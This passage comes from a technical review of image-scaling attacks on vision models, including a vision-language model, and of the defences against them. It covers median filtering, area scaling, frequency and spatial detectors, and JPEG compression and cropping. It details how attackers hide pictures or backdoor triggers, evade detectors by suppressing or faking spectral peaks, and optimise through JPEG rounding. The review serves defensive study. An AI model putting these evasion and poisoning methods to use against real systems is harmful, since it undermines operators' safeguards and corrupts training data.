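The 2020 and 2021 results conflict less than the claims drawn from them, because the two groups asked different questions. Quiring and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make the model receive an image of the attacker's choice while people saw a different one. The median filter prevents this. Gao and colleagues agree, but they asked whether the scaling step still makes adversarial examples easier to create, and found that it does even with the median filter.

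The choice of defense depends on the system. A hidden picture works against any model behind the same scaling function, and needs no further queries once the attacker knows that function. Hidden pictures are also the threat to training data that people inspect at full size. The median filter is a sound defense against them when replacing the scaling function is impractical. An adversarial example targets one model's errors and took thousands of queries in these tests. Area scaling is the better defense where attackers can make that many.

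However, even area scaling removes only the advantage that an attacker gains from the scaling step. A network that is vulnerable to adversarial examples remains vulnerable even with a perfect scaler. The attack on the classifier alone still succeeded in a third of cases after 10,000 queries, with changes too small to see.

### Simpler measures and what they cost

The simplest defence is to reject every image that is not already the model's input size. This causes little inconvenience when all images come from one sensor with a fixed format, but a public service cannot expect its users to upload photographs of exactly 224 by 224 pixels. It can cap the scaling ratio instead. At a ratio of 2 and an average difference of 100 brightness levels, the distortion formula gives a PSNR of 14 dB for nearest-neighbour scaling and 8 dB for bilinear scaling, so a hidden picture would be easy to see. Users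 must then shrink large photographs before uploading them. If an app does this for them with a vulnerable scaling function, the attack still works.

A service could also delete a few random rows and columns before scaling, so that the attacker cannot predict which pixels the function will read. Deleting a single column from an image 1,792 pixels wide is not enough, because it moves each sampling point by less than one pixel, and much of a picture hidden for nearest-neighbour scaling could survive. More deletions shift the points further but leave jagged breaks in straight lines.

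An attacker could adapt to random deletion by writing each target value to a 3-by-3 patch of pixels, which tolerates a shift of one pixel in any direction. This lowers the PSNR by 9.5 dB, but the attacker can recover the loss by tripling the side length of the source image. Neither Quiring and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested random deletion.

Ordinary filters, which treat all pixels alike, can also stop the standard attack. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) applies the attack to a camera's raw sensor data, which software later converts into a colour picture and shrinks. Both an average filter and a median filter reduced the attack's success rate to 0. The paper still describes them as not necessarily reliable, because a single filter window may contain both clean and altered points. The selective filters address this by leaving out the suspect pixels, but the defender must know exactly which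 pixels the scaling function will read.

Gao and colleagues point out that switching to robust scaling can mean replacing a library, losing some accuracy or retraining the model, which makes an added filter more attractive to operators. A new model largely avoids these problems, because its developers can use area or antialiased scaling from the start of training. Attacks by Trail of Bits still worked five years after the defences were published, so not every system had adopted them.

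### Newer attacks that robust scaling does not stop

Both defences assume that the hidden content is in a small set of pixels. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested preventive measures against hidden text that is part of a picture's coarse structure. They gave 100 images to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, first at 512 by 512 pixels and then reduced to 64 by 64.

| Measure | Attack success |
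|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area scaling | 67% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 67% |
| Smoothing with a Gaussian filter | 67% |
| Random masking of parts of the image | 68% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The result for area scaling is unsurprising because the text is coarse, but the median-filter result is less conclusive. Under Quiring and colleagues' rule, a ratio of 8 requires a window of 16 by 16 pixels, which might erase thin letters along with the fine detail. The test also used the extreme reduction to 64 pixels, at which this attack works best.

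Robust scaling might even help the attack by Zou and colleagues. In that attack, a fine pattern cancels the effect of a coarse adversarial pattern until resizing removes the fine one. Area scaling removes fine patterns more thoroughly than a function that skips pixels, so it could trigger the attack more reliably. A defender would have to make the model resistant to the coarse pattern or compare the model's outputs before and after resizing.

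## Laboratory tests of detection

Robust scaling and image reconstruction keep a hidden picture from reaching the model, but the operator never learns that someone sent one. A company about to train on public images, or to release its own collection, may want to know whether anyone has tampered with them. A service may want to trace the account behind an attack. In 2023, Quiring and colleagues gave two more reasons for detection: a one-time check can suit a system for which robust scaling is too slow, and the owner of a proprietary system may be unable to replace its scaling function. A detector can run in front of such a system without changing it.

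Most detectors need the output size, and many also need the scaling function. A service knows both for its own pipeline, but the publisher of a data set doesn't know how others will resize the images. The publisher would have to repeat the check for every common input size, and each check would add another chance of false alarms.

### Why evenly spaced changes create peaks

Frequency analysis describes an image as a sum of waves and records the strength of each wave in a spectrum. For a row of n pixels, position k in the spectrum represents the wave that completes k cycles across the row.

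Suppose nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks a row of 12 pixels to 3, and an attacker lowers pixels 1, 5 and 9 by 100 levels each. A wave with three cycles across the row repeats every 4 pixels, so the altered pixels fall at the same point in its cycle and their effects add up to 300. For a wave with one cycle across the row, they fall a third of a cycle apart and cancel out. The changes therefore appear in the spectrum only at positions 0, 3, 6 and 9, the multiples of the output size.

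The same holds for any row in which the attacker changes every β-th pixel. If δₗ is the change to the pixel at position lβ, the spectrum of the changes is

F(k) = Σₗ δₗ · exp(−2πi · klβ/n) = Σₗ δₗ · exp(−2πi · kl/n′)

because β = n/n′. Increasing k by n′ multiplies every term by 1, so the spectrum repeats every n′ positions. In a real attack the changes vary from pixel to pixel, which spreads each peak into a copy of the spectrum of a small picture, the difference between the target and the shrunken source. Slow waves dominate most pictures, so each copy is usually strongest near its centre.

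For an image reduced from 1,792 to 224 pixels a side, there are 64 such positions in two dimensions. One is the centre of the spectrum, which is bright in every image, and the other 63 can be checked for signs of an attack. Attacks on bilinear and bicubic scaling alter more pixels for each output pixel, but on the same grid, so the peaks appear in the same positions. When the scaling ratio is not a whole number, the spacing of the altered pixels alternates between two values, which adds weaker peaks between the main ones.

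Quiring and colleagues built two detectors on this. The one they call peak distance works as follows:

1. Compute the spectrum, on a logarithmic scale so that weak waves remain visible.
2. Calculate the expected peak positions from the output size.
3. Divide the spectrum into one region for each expected peak, leaving out the centre.
4. Find the strongest point in each region and measure its distance from the expected position.
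5. Average the distances, and report an attack if the average is small.

The other detector, peak spectrum, averages the strength in a small window around each expected position and ranks this average against all the values in the spectrum. Ordinary photographs can have peaks too, for example from the bars of a radiator grille, but these rarely fall on the expected grid.

### Comparing an image with a changed copy

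Spatial analysis works on the pixels themselves. Its oldest form, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2019, shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. A clean photograph becomes blurred, whereas the crafted sheep picture turns into a picture of a wolf.

Xiao and colleagues compared brightness histograms, but the comparison can also use the mean squared error, PSNR or the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

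The defender can instead use the selective median filter to replace the pixels that the scaler reads, then compare the result with the uploaded image. A large difference means that those pixels did not fit their surroundings.

A small backdoor trigger changes too little of the image for either comparison to detect, so Quiring and colleagues also divided images into patches. Their patch-clean filter scales the image with and without cleaning, calculates the PSNR for each pair of patches, and checks whether one patch's PSNR is far below the average. A targeted version works at full size and examines only the pixels that the scaler reads.

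### Decamouflage

*Decamouflage* (2020) combines three tests by majority vote. The first shrinks the image and enlarges it again. The second applies a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest one in a small window and so spreads the attacker's dark pixels. The third counts bright points near the centre of the frequency spectrum and reports an attack if there are at least two.

*Decamouflage* set its thresholds using 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack images from one collection, then tested them on the same number of each from another. A vote among its tests was right in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.8% when the thresholds were set without any attack images. The published version, a year later, gave this second figure as 98.5%. On an ordinary desktop computer, the frequency test took 3 milliseconds per image and the slowest test took 174.

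*Decamouflage* rejected the brightness histogram as a measure, citing Quiring and Rieck's poisoning experiments. Those experiments support a more limited criticism, because the histogram detected most ordinary attacks that changed the whole picture.

### The 2023 evaluation

Quiring and colleagues compared 19 detection methods on seven combinations of library and scaling function: nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour in Pillow. They paired 1,000 source and target images from ImageNet and kept only attacks that produced the target and still resembled the source. This left 585 attack images for each combination, to which they added 585 clean images. They used half of each group to set the thresholds, at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the other half to test them.

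The tests covered three cases. In the first, the attacker replaced the whole picture. In the second, the target was a blend of 30% of the new picture and 70% of the original. In the third, the attacker added only a black square, which measured 15 by 15 pixels in the scaled image.

| Method | Whole picture | 30% blend | Small square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
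| Median filter, compared by SSIM | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, histogram | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Shrink and enlarge, PSNR | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
| Targeted patch-clean filter | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Patch-clean filter | 50.0% | 60% or less | 75.7% |
| Frequency test from *Decamouflage* | 50.0% | 60% or less | 50.0% |

These accuracies average the share of attacks found and the share of clean images passed, so a detector that never reports an attack scores 50%. Peak spectrum passed 98.9% of clean images and had an accuracy of 89.8% on the small square, so it found about 81% of the attacks. The two patch methods found only about 54% and 53%, although Quiring and colleagues describe spatial analysis as finding at least three out of four.

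Detection also depends on the kind of trigger. Peak spectrum reached 93.0% on a somewhat larger black circle but 78.8% on a rainbow-coloured square, which corresponds to detecting roughly 59% of the squares. A multicoloured filling contains changes of different sizes and directions, which weakens the peaks. Calibrating the detector on one trigger and testing it on another made almost no difference, as expected, because the false-positive threshold depends on clean images.

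Wider kernels made the frequency methods more accurate and the filters less accurate. For the small square in TensorFlow, peak spectrum's accuracy rose from 84.8% with nearest-neighbour scaling to 93.5% with bicubic, while the targeted patch-clean filter's fell from 86.2% to 62.0%. An attack on bicubic scaling has to alter more pixels, which strengthens the peaks but gives the filter more to reconstruct.

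### Why the 2023 results contradict Decamouflage

All the methods from *Decamouflage* did worse in the later evaluation, some of them drastically.

| Method | *Decamouflage* | 2023 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge, mean squared error | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Shrink and enlarge, SSIM | 99.0% | 76.2% |
| Minimum filter, mean squared error | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 99.3% | 85.2% |
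| Frequency test | 98.9% | 50.0% |

How the thresholds were chosen probably explains little of this. When *Decamouflage* set them using only clean images and accepted 1% false alarms, much as the 2023 evaluation did, the shrink-and-enlarge test still reached 99.5% and the minimum filter 99.2%.

The frequency test had an accuracy of 50% and no false positives in 2023, so it flagged nothing. Quiring and colleagues attribute this to peaks that occur naturally in clean images, but those would cause false alarms, and there were none. A likelier cause is the low-pass filter that the test applies before counting peaks, which keeps only frequencies within a certain radius of the spectrum's centre. With an output of 224 pixels, the nearest attack peaks lie 224 positions from the centre. A filter with a smaller radius would remove them all and leave one bright point, as in a clean image. *Decamouflage*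 does not state the radius. With a threshold fitted to the new data, the test reached 76.7% accuracy, far below the methods that calculate where the peaks should be.

The scaling ratio may explain the result for the minimum filter. At a ratio of 2, a window of 2 by 2 pixels can spread one dark pixel over a whole block, but at a ratio of 8 it can spread it over only 4 of the block's 64 pixels. *Decamouflage* doesn't report its ratios either. Its attack images also didn't have to look like the originals, and poorly disguised attacks are easier to detect. The 2023 evaluation removed such images.

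The two studies also disagree about PSNR. *Decamouflage* found that PSNR could not separate clean from attacked images, while the mean squared error did so almost perfectly. These findings cannot both be true, because PSNR is calculated from the mean squared error. The study's threshold of 1,715 for the error is equivalent to a PSNR threshold of 15.8 dB. Quiring and colleagues suspect an integer overflow in the code. In their evaluation, the two measures gave identical results.

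### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can alter the peaks after making the attack image. To evade peak spectrum, Quiring and colleagues multiplied the frequencies inside the detector's windows by a factor between 0 and 1. To evade peak distance, they left the real peaks alone and added a false one in the corners of each region, so that the strongest point was no longer at the expected position.

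The published accuracies for these tests fall to about 33%, which is consistent with a detector missing every attack in a test set of 293 clean and 585 attack images. The table's detection rates for attacks assume a test set of that composition. The PSNR compares the attack image with its source.

| Hidden content and detector | Attacker's change | Attacks found | Attack still works | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
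| Whole picture, peak spectrum | None | 100% | 100% | 23.5 dB |
| | Peaks cut to 20% | 45% | 84% | 18.0 dB |
| | Peaks removed | 0% | 73% | 17.0 dB |
| Whole picture, peak distance | Weak false peaks | 43% | 99% | 19.4 dB |
| | Stronger false peaks | 25% | 98% | 18.2 dB |
| Small square, peak spectrum | None | 81% | 78% | 43.7 dB |
| | Peaks cut to 20% | 23% | 77% | 34.4 dB |
| | Peaks removed | 0% | 78% | 32.8 dB |
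| Small square, peak distance | Weak false peaks | 0% | 83% | 22.8 dB |

When an attacker replaces the whole picture, evading the peak spectrum detector makes the output a mixture of old and new content and reduces the attack image's brightness and contrast. When the attacker hides only a small square, the backdoor still works as often as before after evading the same detector, and the image remains very close to the original. Quiring and colleagues suggest inverting the threshold when an attacker has suppressed the peaks too strongly, which would raise the accuracy from 33% to 67%. If the reconstruction of the test set is right, the inverted detector would flag every image, including clean ones.

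There are no comparable measurements for the spatial methods. Quiring and colleagues argue from the methods' design that they hold up. Enlarging an image uses every pixel of the small version, so if shrinking produces a wolf, the enlarged copy must show the wolf too. For the median filter, they rely on their 2020 experiments, in which attackers who defeated the filter usually left visible traces of the target.

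This makes spatial detection harder to evade, but how much harder depends on how the images are compared. The histogram test also shrinks and enlarges the image, yet Quiring and Rieck weakened it by matching brightness distributions. That does not work against PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, but an attacker can choose a source that resembles the target. In the 2020 tests of area scaling, the closest pairs had an average PSNR of about 16 dB. Such pairs would score near the 15.8 dB threshold of *Decamouflage*, so some would probably pass. The patch methods might miss a small trigger spread over several patches, but nobody tested this.

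Combining frequency and spatial methods forces an attacker to evade both. Peak distance together with the SSIM comparison after median filtering found every whole-picture attack, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Four methods deciding by majority had perfect accuracy against ordinary attacks, but two of the four were frequency methods, so an attacker who evades both leaves at most two votes against the image, too few for a majority. Flagging the image on any single vote avoids this problem, but it raised the false-positive rate of the same four methods from 0 to 0.54%.

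None of these detectors is suited to text hidden in the coarse structure of a generated scene, because such an image has no grid of altered pixels. ScaleGuard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, checks whether a vision-language model interprets an image the same way at several sizes. It reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against attackers who had one round to adapt to it, the success rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%, and ScaleGuard rejected none of the clean control images. This kind of check requires the service to process each image several times.

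### A million images a day

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million images a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, checking them would take about 28 hours. Attack images are presumably rare, so most flagged images would be harmless. The table is based on an assumed 100 attacks among the million images and a detector that finds them all.

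| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of flagged images that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.54% | 5,400 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 17% |

Peak distance had no false positives on whole-picture attacks, but the test contained only about 293 clean photographs, so the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The seven combinations of library and function don't enlarge the sample, because the detector uses the uploaded image and the output size, which were the same in all seven. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a service would need about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms. The images should come from its own traffic, because screenshots, scans and patterned fabrics may contain more regular patterns than the photographs in ImageNet.

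The service can also make false alarms less disruptive by applying a median filter or area scaling to flagged images instead of rejecting them. A false alarm then adds only a little computing time, and reviewers need to look only at accounts that trigger many alarms.

False alarms matter less when auditing training data, because the owner can discard 1% of a million images once and lose little, but missed attacks matter more. Suppose 5% of the images contain a hidden black square and peak spectrum finds 81% of them. It would miss about 9,500, or 1% of the collection. In a test by Quiring and colleagues on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, altering 1% of the training data was enough for a backdoor to work 68% of the time. But the detector would also flag about 50,000 images when the owner expected 10,000, which is reason enough to distrust the source of the data and not just the flagged files.

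## Laboratory tests with JPEG compression, cropping and transparency

Other steps besides resizing often alter an image before it reaches a model. Websites recompress uploads, training programs crop pictures at random, and some software drops the transparency channel of a PNG file. Compression and cropping can ruin an attacker's pixel changes, so researchers proposed both as defences against adversarial examples. Attackers then learned to include these steps in their calculations, and some now build images that stay harmless until such a step has run.

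### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG stores fine detail less exactly than coarse structure. As Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, sets out, the encoder works as follows:

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and reduces the resolution of the colour channels, because people notice colour detail less.
2. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
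3. It applies a cosine transform, which expresses each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. The strength of a pattern is its coefficient.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.

The encoder then compresses the whole numbers without further loss, and the decoder multiplies them by the same step sizes. A coefficient F with step size Q therefore becomes Q · round(F/Q).

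The JPEG quality factor q sets the step sizes. At q = 50, the standard table for brightness has step sizes from 10 to 121, and the larger ones are mostly for fine patterns. For other settings, the encoder multiplies the table by s/100, where s is 5,000/q when q is below 50 and 200 − 2q when q is 50 or more. A step size of 40 in the standard table becomes 20 at q = 75 and 8 at q = 90.

Suppose the coefficient for this pattern of narrow stripes is 83 in one block. An attacker can raise it by 5, which changes each pixel by at most about one brightness level, or by 12, which changes each by at most about two. The table shows the coefficient after decoding.

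| Quality factor | Step size | Unaltered (83) | Raised by 5 (88) | Raised by 12 (95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8 | 80 | 88 | 96 |
| 75 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 50 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

At quality 75, 83/20 and 88/20 both round to 4, so a change from 83 to 88 disappears. But 95/20 rounds to 5, so a change from 83 to 95 survives and grows from 12 to 20. A small change can also survive if the coefficient is close to a rounding threshold. A change from 89 to 91, for example, moves the decoded value from 80 to 100.

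In ordinary photographs, most fine patterns have coefficients near zero, where JPEG rounds away any change smaller than half a quantization step. JPEG therefore removes faint, fine-grained noise and mostly preserves coarse changes. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that at quality 50, 56.5% of the energy in the finest patterns survived, compared with at least 95% in the coarsest.

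### Compression and cropping as defences

In 2016, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Zoubin Ghahramani and Daniel Roy found that JPEG compression, even at a quality factor of 75, often restored much of the accuracy that a classifier had lost to adversarial examples. It did not do so reliably, and it failed against larger perturbations.

Nilaksh Das and colleagues at Georgia Tech retrained copies of a network on images of different quality, then combined the copies' answers. *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* reports that compression made two standard attacks less successful on CIFAR-10 and on images of German traffic signs, and that combining the networks reduced the attacks' success further. The group's 2018 system, Shield, also randomized the compression quality. On ImageNet, it stopped up to 94% of black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not know the network, and 98% of gray-box attacks,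 in which the attacker knows the network but not the defence.

In 2018, Chuan Guo and colleagues compared JPEG compression with several other image transformations as defences. One averaged a classifier's predictions over random crops of the image, enlarged to the usual input size. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks.

These figures come from attacks that did not account for the defence. Georgia Tech, for example, computed its attacks on the original network rather than the retrained one. The results show that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, but they don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

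Compression also worsens performance on clean images. Reich tested networks for classification, object detection and image segmentation across the whole range of quality factors. All of them got worse as compression increased, and performance almost collapsed at the lowest settings. Smaller classifiers tended to lose more accuracy than larger ones. An operator who lowers the quality factor to remove stronger perturbations therefore loses accuracy on every user's pictures.

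### Optimising through random crops and rounding

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated these defences in 2018. Most strong attacks on a known network use its gradient to decide how to change the image, and JPEG's rounding makes that gradient useless. In the example above, raising the coefficient from 83 to 84 at quality 75 has no effect on the decoded image, so the computed gradient is zero and the attacker cannot tell whether to raise or lower the coefficient. Random cropping does not remove the gradient, but a change that works for one crop may fail for the next.

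Their answer to randomness was to optimise over many transformations at once, a technique called expectation over transformation. If t is a random transformation, f the classifier, L its error and y the correct label, the attacker looks for a small change δ to the image x that solves

maximise E_t [ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ]

The attacker takes several random crops of the image, computes the gradient for each one and uses the average to adjust the image. This favours changes that mislead the classifier wherever the crop falls.

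For the rounding, they substituted a usable gradient. The attacker repeats four steps:

1. Compress the current image with real JPEG and run the classifier on the result.
2. Compute how the error depends on each pixel of the compressed image.
3. Use these values as if they belonged to the uncompressed image, treating JPEG as a step that changes nothing.
4. Adjust the uncompressed image slightly in the direction they indicate.

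This shortcut is right on average. Suppose a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of the step size Q. A change c smaller than Q then crosses a rounding threshold with probability c/Q, and if it does, the decoded value moves by Q. The expected movement is therefore c, the same as without rounding. The attacker adds up the effects of thousands of coefficients, so errors in individual coefficients matter little.

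With these techniques, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of the strongest defence by Guo and colleagues to 0%. The two techniques can also be combined, so in principle choosing the quality factor at random does not prevent an attack. *The Efficacy of Shield under Different Threat Models* (2019) re-examined Shield against attackers with different amounts of information. It counted an attack as successful only if the system reported the class it had originally considered least likely, which is a strict test because other classes are easier to reach. It also questioned Shield's practice of retraining all the networks from a single pre-trained one. Networks with a common origin tend to make similar mistakes, so combining them adds less protection than their number suggests.

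### Attacks that survive compression

Another way to handle rounding is to replace it with a smooth function that has a useful gradient. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, did this in 2017, before the defences above had run their course. According to Reich, their substitute for round(x) was

round(x) + (x − round(x))³

The slope of Shin and Song's approximation of rounding is 3(x − round(x))², which is 0.07 at 4.15 and 0.61 at 4.45. The attack therefore concentrates on coefficients near a rounding threshold, where a small change has a large effect. To cover different compression levels, Shin and Song attacked several copies of the classifier at once, each with its own level. Their success rate against a classifier protected by JPEG was up to 691 times that of the ordinary attack. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the ordinary attack must have succeeded at most 0.14%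 of the time in that case, so the ratio mainly reflects how rarely the ordinary attack worked.

Early substitutes also left out details of real JPEG. In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) found that this matters most at low quality. At a quality factor of 1, the scaling rule multiplies the standard step sizes by 50, so a step size of 16 becomes 800. Real encoders cap step sizes at 255, but the earlier substitutes didn't, so they erased far more than JPEG would. Adding the missing caps and rounding produced output that was closer to real JPEG than the best earlier method's, by 3.47 dB on average and by 9.51 dB under strong compression.

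For most attackers, the improvement is smaller than these figures indicate. Between quality 11 and 99, Reich measured a PSNR of 43.8 dB for the new version and 41.1 dB for its best predecessor, so both match standard JPEG very closely. This range includes the quality factors of 50 to 95 that Fardin and colleagues assume social media platforms use.

The attacker's guess about the JPEG quality factor matters more. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, 2025) extended the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change to an image that produces a wrong label. The researchers knew the classifier's weights and measured how often the attack still worked after compression.

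| Attack | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.067 |
| JPEG included at one fixed setting | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% | 0.068 |
| JPEG included, made to cover several settings | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 0.121 |

The attack designed for a single JPEG quality setting, apparently 80, was six times as successful as the ordinary attack at that setting, with hardly any more distortion. At quality 90 it did worse than the ordinary attack, even though milder compression should be easier to survive, because its changes were fitted to the rounding thresholds of a different quantization table. Designing the attack for several settings solved this but required 77% more distortion.

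Some attackers can read the compression setting from a JPEG file, which contains its own table of step sizes. Anyone can upload a picture to a social network, download it again and read the table. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) builds an attack for this situation, using a simulated network whose JPEG layer has a quality factor estimated from data. An attacker can't read the table when a classification service recompresses images internally, because the service returns only labels. The attacker then has to infer the setting or make the attack work across a range of settings.

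The same methods can also be used for protection. Fardin and colleagues add faint changes to photographs of faces so that an image generator trained on them won't learn the person's appearance, even after a platform compresses the pictures. They treat rounding as a step that changes nothing, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did, and gradually lower the minimum quality factor from 95 to 50 while optimising. They report that 91.3% of the protective effect survives JPEG compression, but they tested only four images and measured a training error instead of looking at generated faces. They also suggest that no one had previously optimised adversarial changes through a differentiable JPEG step, but Shin and Song had done so nine years earlier.

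### Attacks that compression or scaling activates

In the camouflaged adversarial attack by Zou and colleagues, described earlier, JPEG compression or downscaling removes a fine pattern c that masks a coarse adversarial pattern a.

The attacker adds two patterns, a and c, to an image x. The goal is for a classifier to give the wrong result on the preprocessed image, P(x + a + c), while a program that checks the uploaded file gives the right result on x + a + c. Zou and colleagues limit the combined change to 16 brightness levels per pixel. They optimise the patterns in two stages because optimising them together worked poorly.

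The first stage trains a network to produce the coarse pattern. Because the attacker doesn't know the target's settings, Zou and colleagues compress the training images with JPEG at quality factors between 20 and 80 and resize them to between 400 and 500 pixels a side. They also add fine detail to the images, so that the network learns to produce a coarse pattern that works even if some of the camouflage remains.

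The second stage adjusts the fine pattern over 100 rounds. It makes the network's internal response to the full image resemble its response to the clean photograph. It also keeps the network's response to the preprocessed image close to its response to the coarse pattern alone. The first stage took about 15 hours, and the second took 1.6 seconds per image.

They made the patterns with ResNet-50 or DenseNet-201 and tested them on 22 networks, using 448-by-448-pixel pictures, one from each ImageNet class. Preprocessing normally combined JPEG compression at quality 50 with downscaling. The 96.3% success rate against hardened networks was 13.5 percentage points higher than the best previous attack's. The rate changed little across the quality factors and image sizes they tried, and stayed above 89% when they first applied other steps, such as cropping, sharpening or filtering.

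The camouflage is less reliable than the attack. Before preprocessing, the network that was used to make the patterns labelled over 97% of the pictures correctly. Hardened networks averaged 84.3%, but ordinary networks averaged only 63.0%. A checker based on an ordinary network would therefore mislabel more than a third of the pictures on average, which might alert the operator. With no second stage, the attack's success rate was 92.8%, but only 7.2% of pictures passed as normal. Ten rounds raised the share that passed as normal to 37.2% and lowered the success rate only to 91.6%.

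More basically, the attack can evade a checker only if the checker receives the picture before any preprocessing. Many classifiers take 224-by-224-pixel inputs, so a checker built on one would have to shrink a 448-pixel picture first, which could activate the attack during the check. An operator can exploit this limit by checking the image in exactly the form the model will receive.

The attack also fails if the pipeline neither compresses nor shrinks the image. The attacker can then apply the preprocessing before uploading, but the result is an ordinary adversarial example without camouflage. Zou and colleagues got their best results with scaling and compression together, because each removes fine detail that the other leaves. A service that recompresses at quality 95 and barely shrinks the image might leave enough of the fine pattern to prevent the attack from taking effect.

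### What compression does to a hidden picture

An image-scaling attack is fragile because it depends on isolated pixels having exact values. Suppose an attacker hides a picture for nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 8. Each JPEG block then contains one altered pixel, even if the pixel grid is offset from the blocks. Lowering that pixel by 100 brightness levels changes all 64 of the block's coefficients, but none by more than 25.

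At quality 50, the standard step size exceeds 50 for 38 of the 64 patterns, so in an otherwise even block, rounding removes the altered pixel's contribution to those 38. At quality 90, no step size exceeds 24, and much more of the altered pixel survives. Compression removes more of a colour change than of a brightness change, because the encoder has already reduced the resolution of the colour channels.

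Quiring and colleagues tested compression in 2023 as a simple way for an attacker to evade detection, but their results also show how well the attack survives compression. The results in the detection column depend on the same assumption about the test set as those in the earlier table of evasion attempts.

| JPEG quality factor | Whole picture: attack still works | Small square: backdoor still works | Small square: found by peak spectrum |
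|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 78% | 81% |
| 90 | 85% | 77% | 78% |
| 80 | 67% | 76% | 72% |
| 70 | 47% | 75% | 67% |
| 60 | 34% | 74% | 62% |
| 50 | 24% | 74% | 57% |

Moderate JPEG compression partly defends against attacks that hide a whole picture. It does little to help the attacker evade detection, since the peak spectrum method still found about 94% of them at quality 50.

The success rates for whole pictures and for the hidden square measure different things, which may partly explain why the square seems almost immune to compression. A whole-picture attack succeeded if VGG19 recognised the same thing in the compressed image as in the uncompressed one. For the square, Quiring and colleagues retrained the network on compressed attack images and tested it on others compressed in the same way, so the square could come out blurred or faint as long as it looked similar each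 time. An attack might do worse if the quality factor differed from the one used in training, or if the attacker later showed the network a clean black square.

An attacker who can upload a PNG file avoids JPEG compression unless the service recompresses the image. Otherwise, the attacker could fill a whole 8-by-8-pixel block with the target value, which JPEG preserves well because the block is uniform. By the earlier formula, keeping the PSNR at 25 dB with an average difference of 100 brightness levels would require a scaling ratio of about 56. For an output of 224 pixels a side, the source image would need to be about 12,500 pixels a side, which many services would reject. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels would halve the required side length but survive compression less well. Optimising the hidden picture through a differentiable version of JPEG might work with a smaller source image, though Quiring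 and colleagues did not try it.

### Cropping, filtering and rotation before scaling

An attacker can work around cropping after scaling with little difficulty. For the ResNet-50 pipeline described earlier, the attacker makes the target image slightly larger and places the wolf in the part that the crop keeps.

Cropping before scaling is harder for an attacker to deal with, but one who knows exactly which region the software will keep can treat that region as the whole image, hide the picture there and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

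If the attacker doesn't know the crop's position, the crop breaks the alignment between the altered pixels and the ones the scaler reads. For example, the software might cut a 1,792-by-1,792 region from an 1,800-by-1,800-pixel image and shrink it to 224 by 224 with OpenCV's bilinear function. The ratio is 8, so the scaler reads two neighbouring pixels out of every eight in each direction. The table shows the effect in one direction if the attacker has assumed that the crop starts at the edge.

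| Crop starts | Pixels read | Strength of the hidden picture |
|---|---|---|
| At the edge | Both altered | 100% |
| 1 pixel later | One altered, one clean | 50% |
| 2 to 6 pixels later | Both clean | 0% |
| 7 pixels later | One clean, one altered | 50% |
| 8 pixels later | Both altered | 100%, moved by one output pixel |

With random shifts of up to seven pixels horizontally and vertically, the hidden picture appears at full strength in only one case in 64. Its average strength is 6.25%, the share of pixels that the attacker has altered. To make the attack independent of the shift, the attacker would have to alter every pixel, which is the same as pasting the target over the source.

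A crop that changes the scaling ratio leaves fragments of the hidden picture. If the software trims 9 pixels from each edge of a 1,792-pixel image and still shrinks it to 224 by 224, the ratio falls from 8 to 7.92. The sampling points then drift relative to the altered pixels and line up with them only at the centre and near the edges. In each direction, the position formula gives three bands about 25 pixels wide where the hidden picture appears at half strength or more. The bands cross in nine patches that cover about 11% of the output, so a classifier's input would mostly show the source image.

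Many training programs crop each image to a random region of random size before resizing, to vary the training images. This should defeat most hidden triggers and poisoned images, because the network would rarely receive the version the attacker intended. Quiring and Rieck shrank the images at a fixed ratio in their poisoning experiments, so their success rates may not carry over to such programs.

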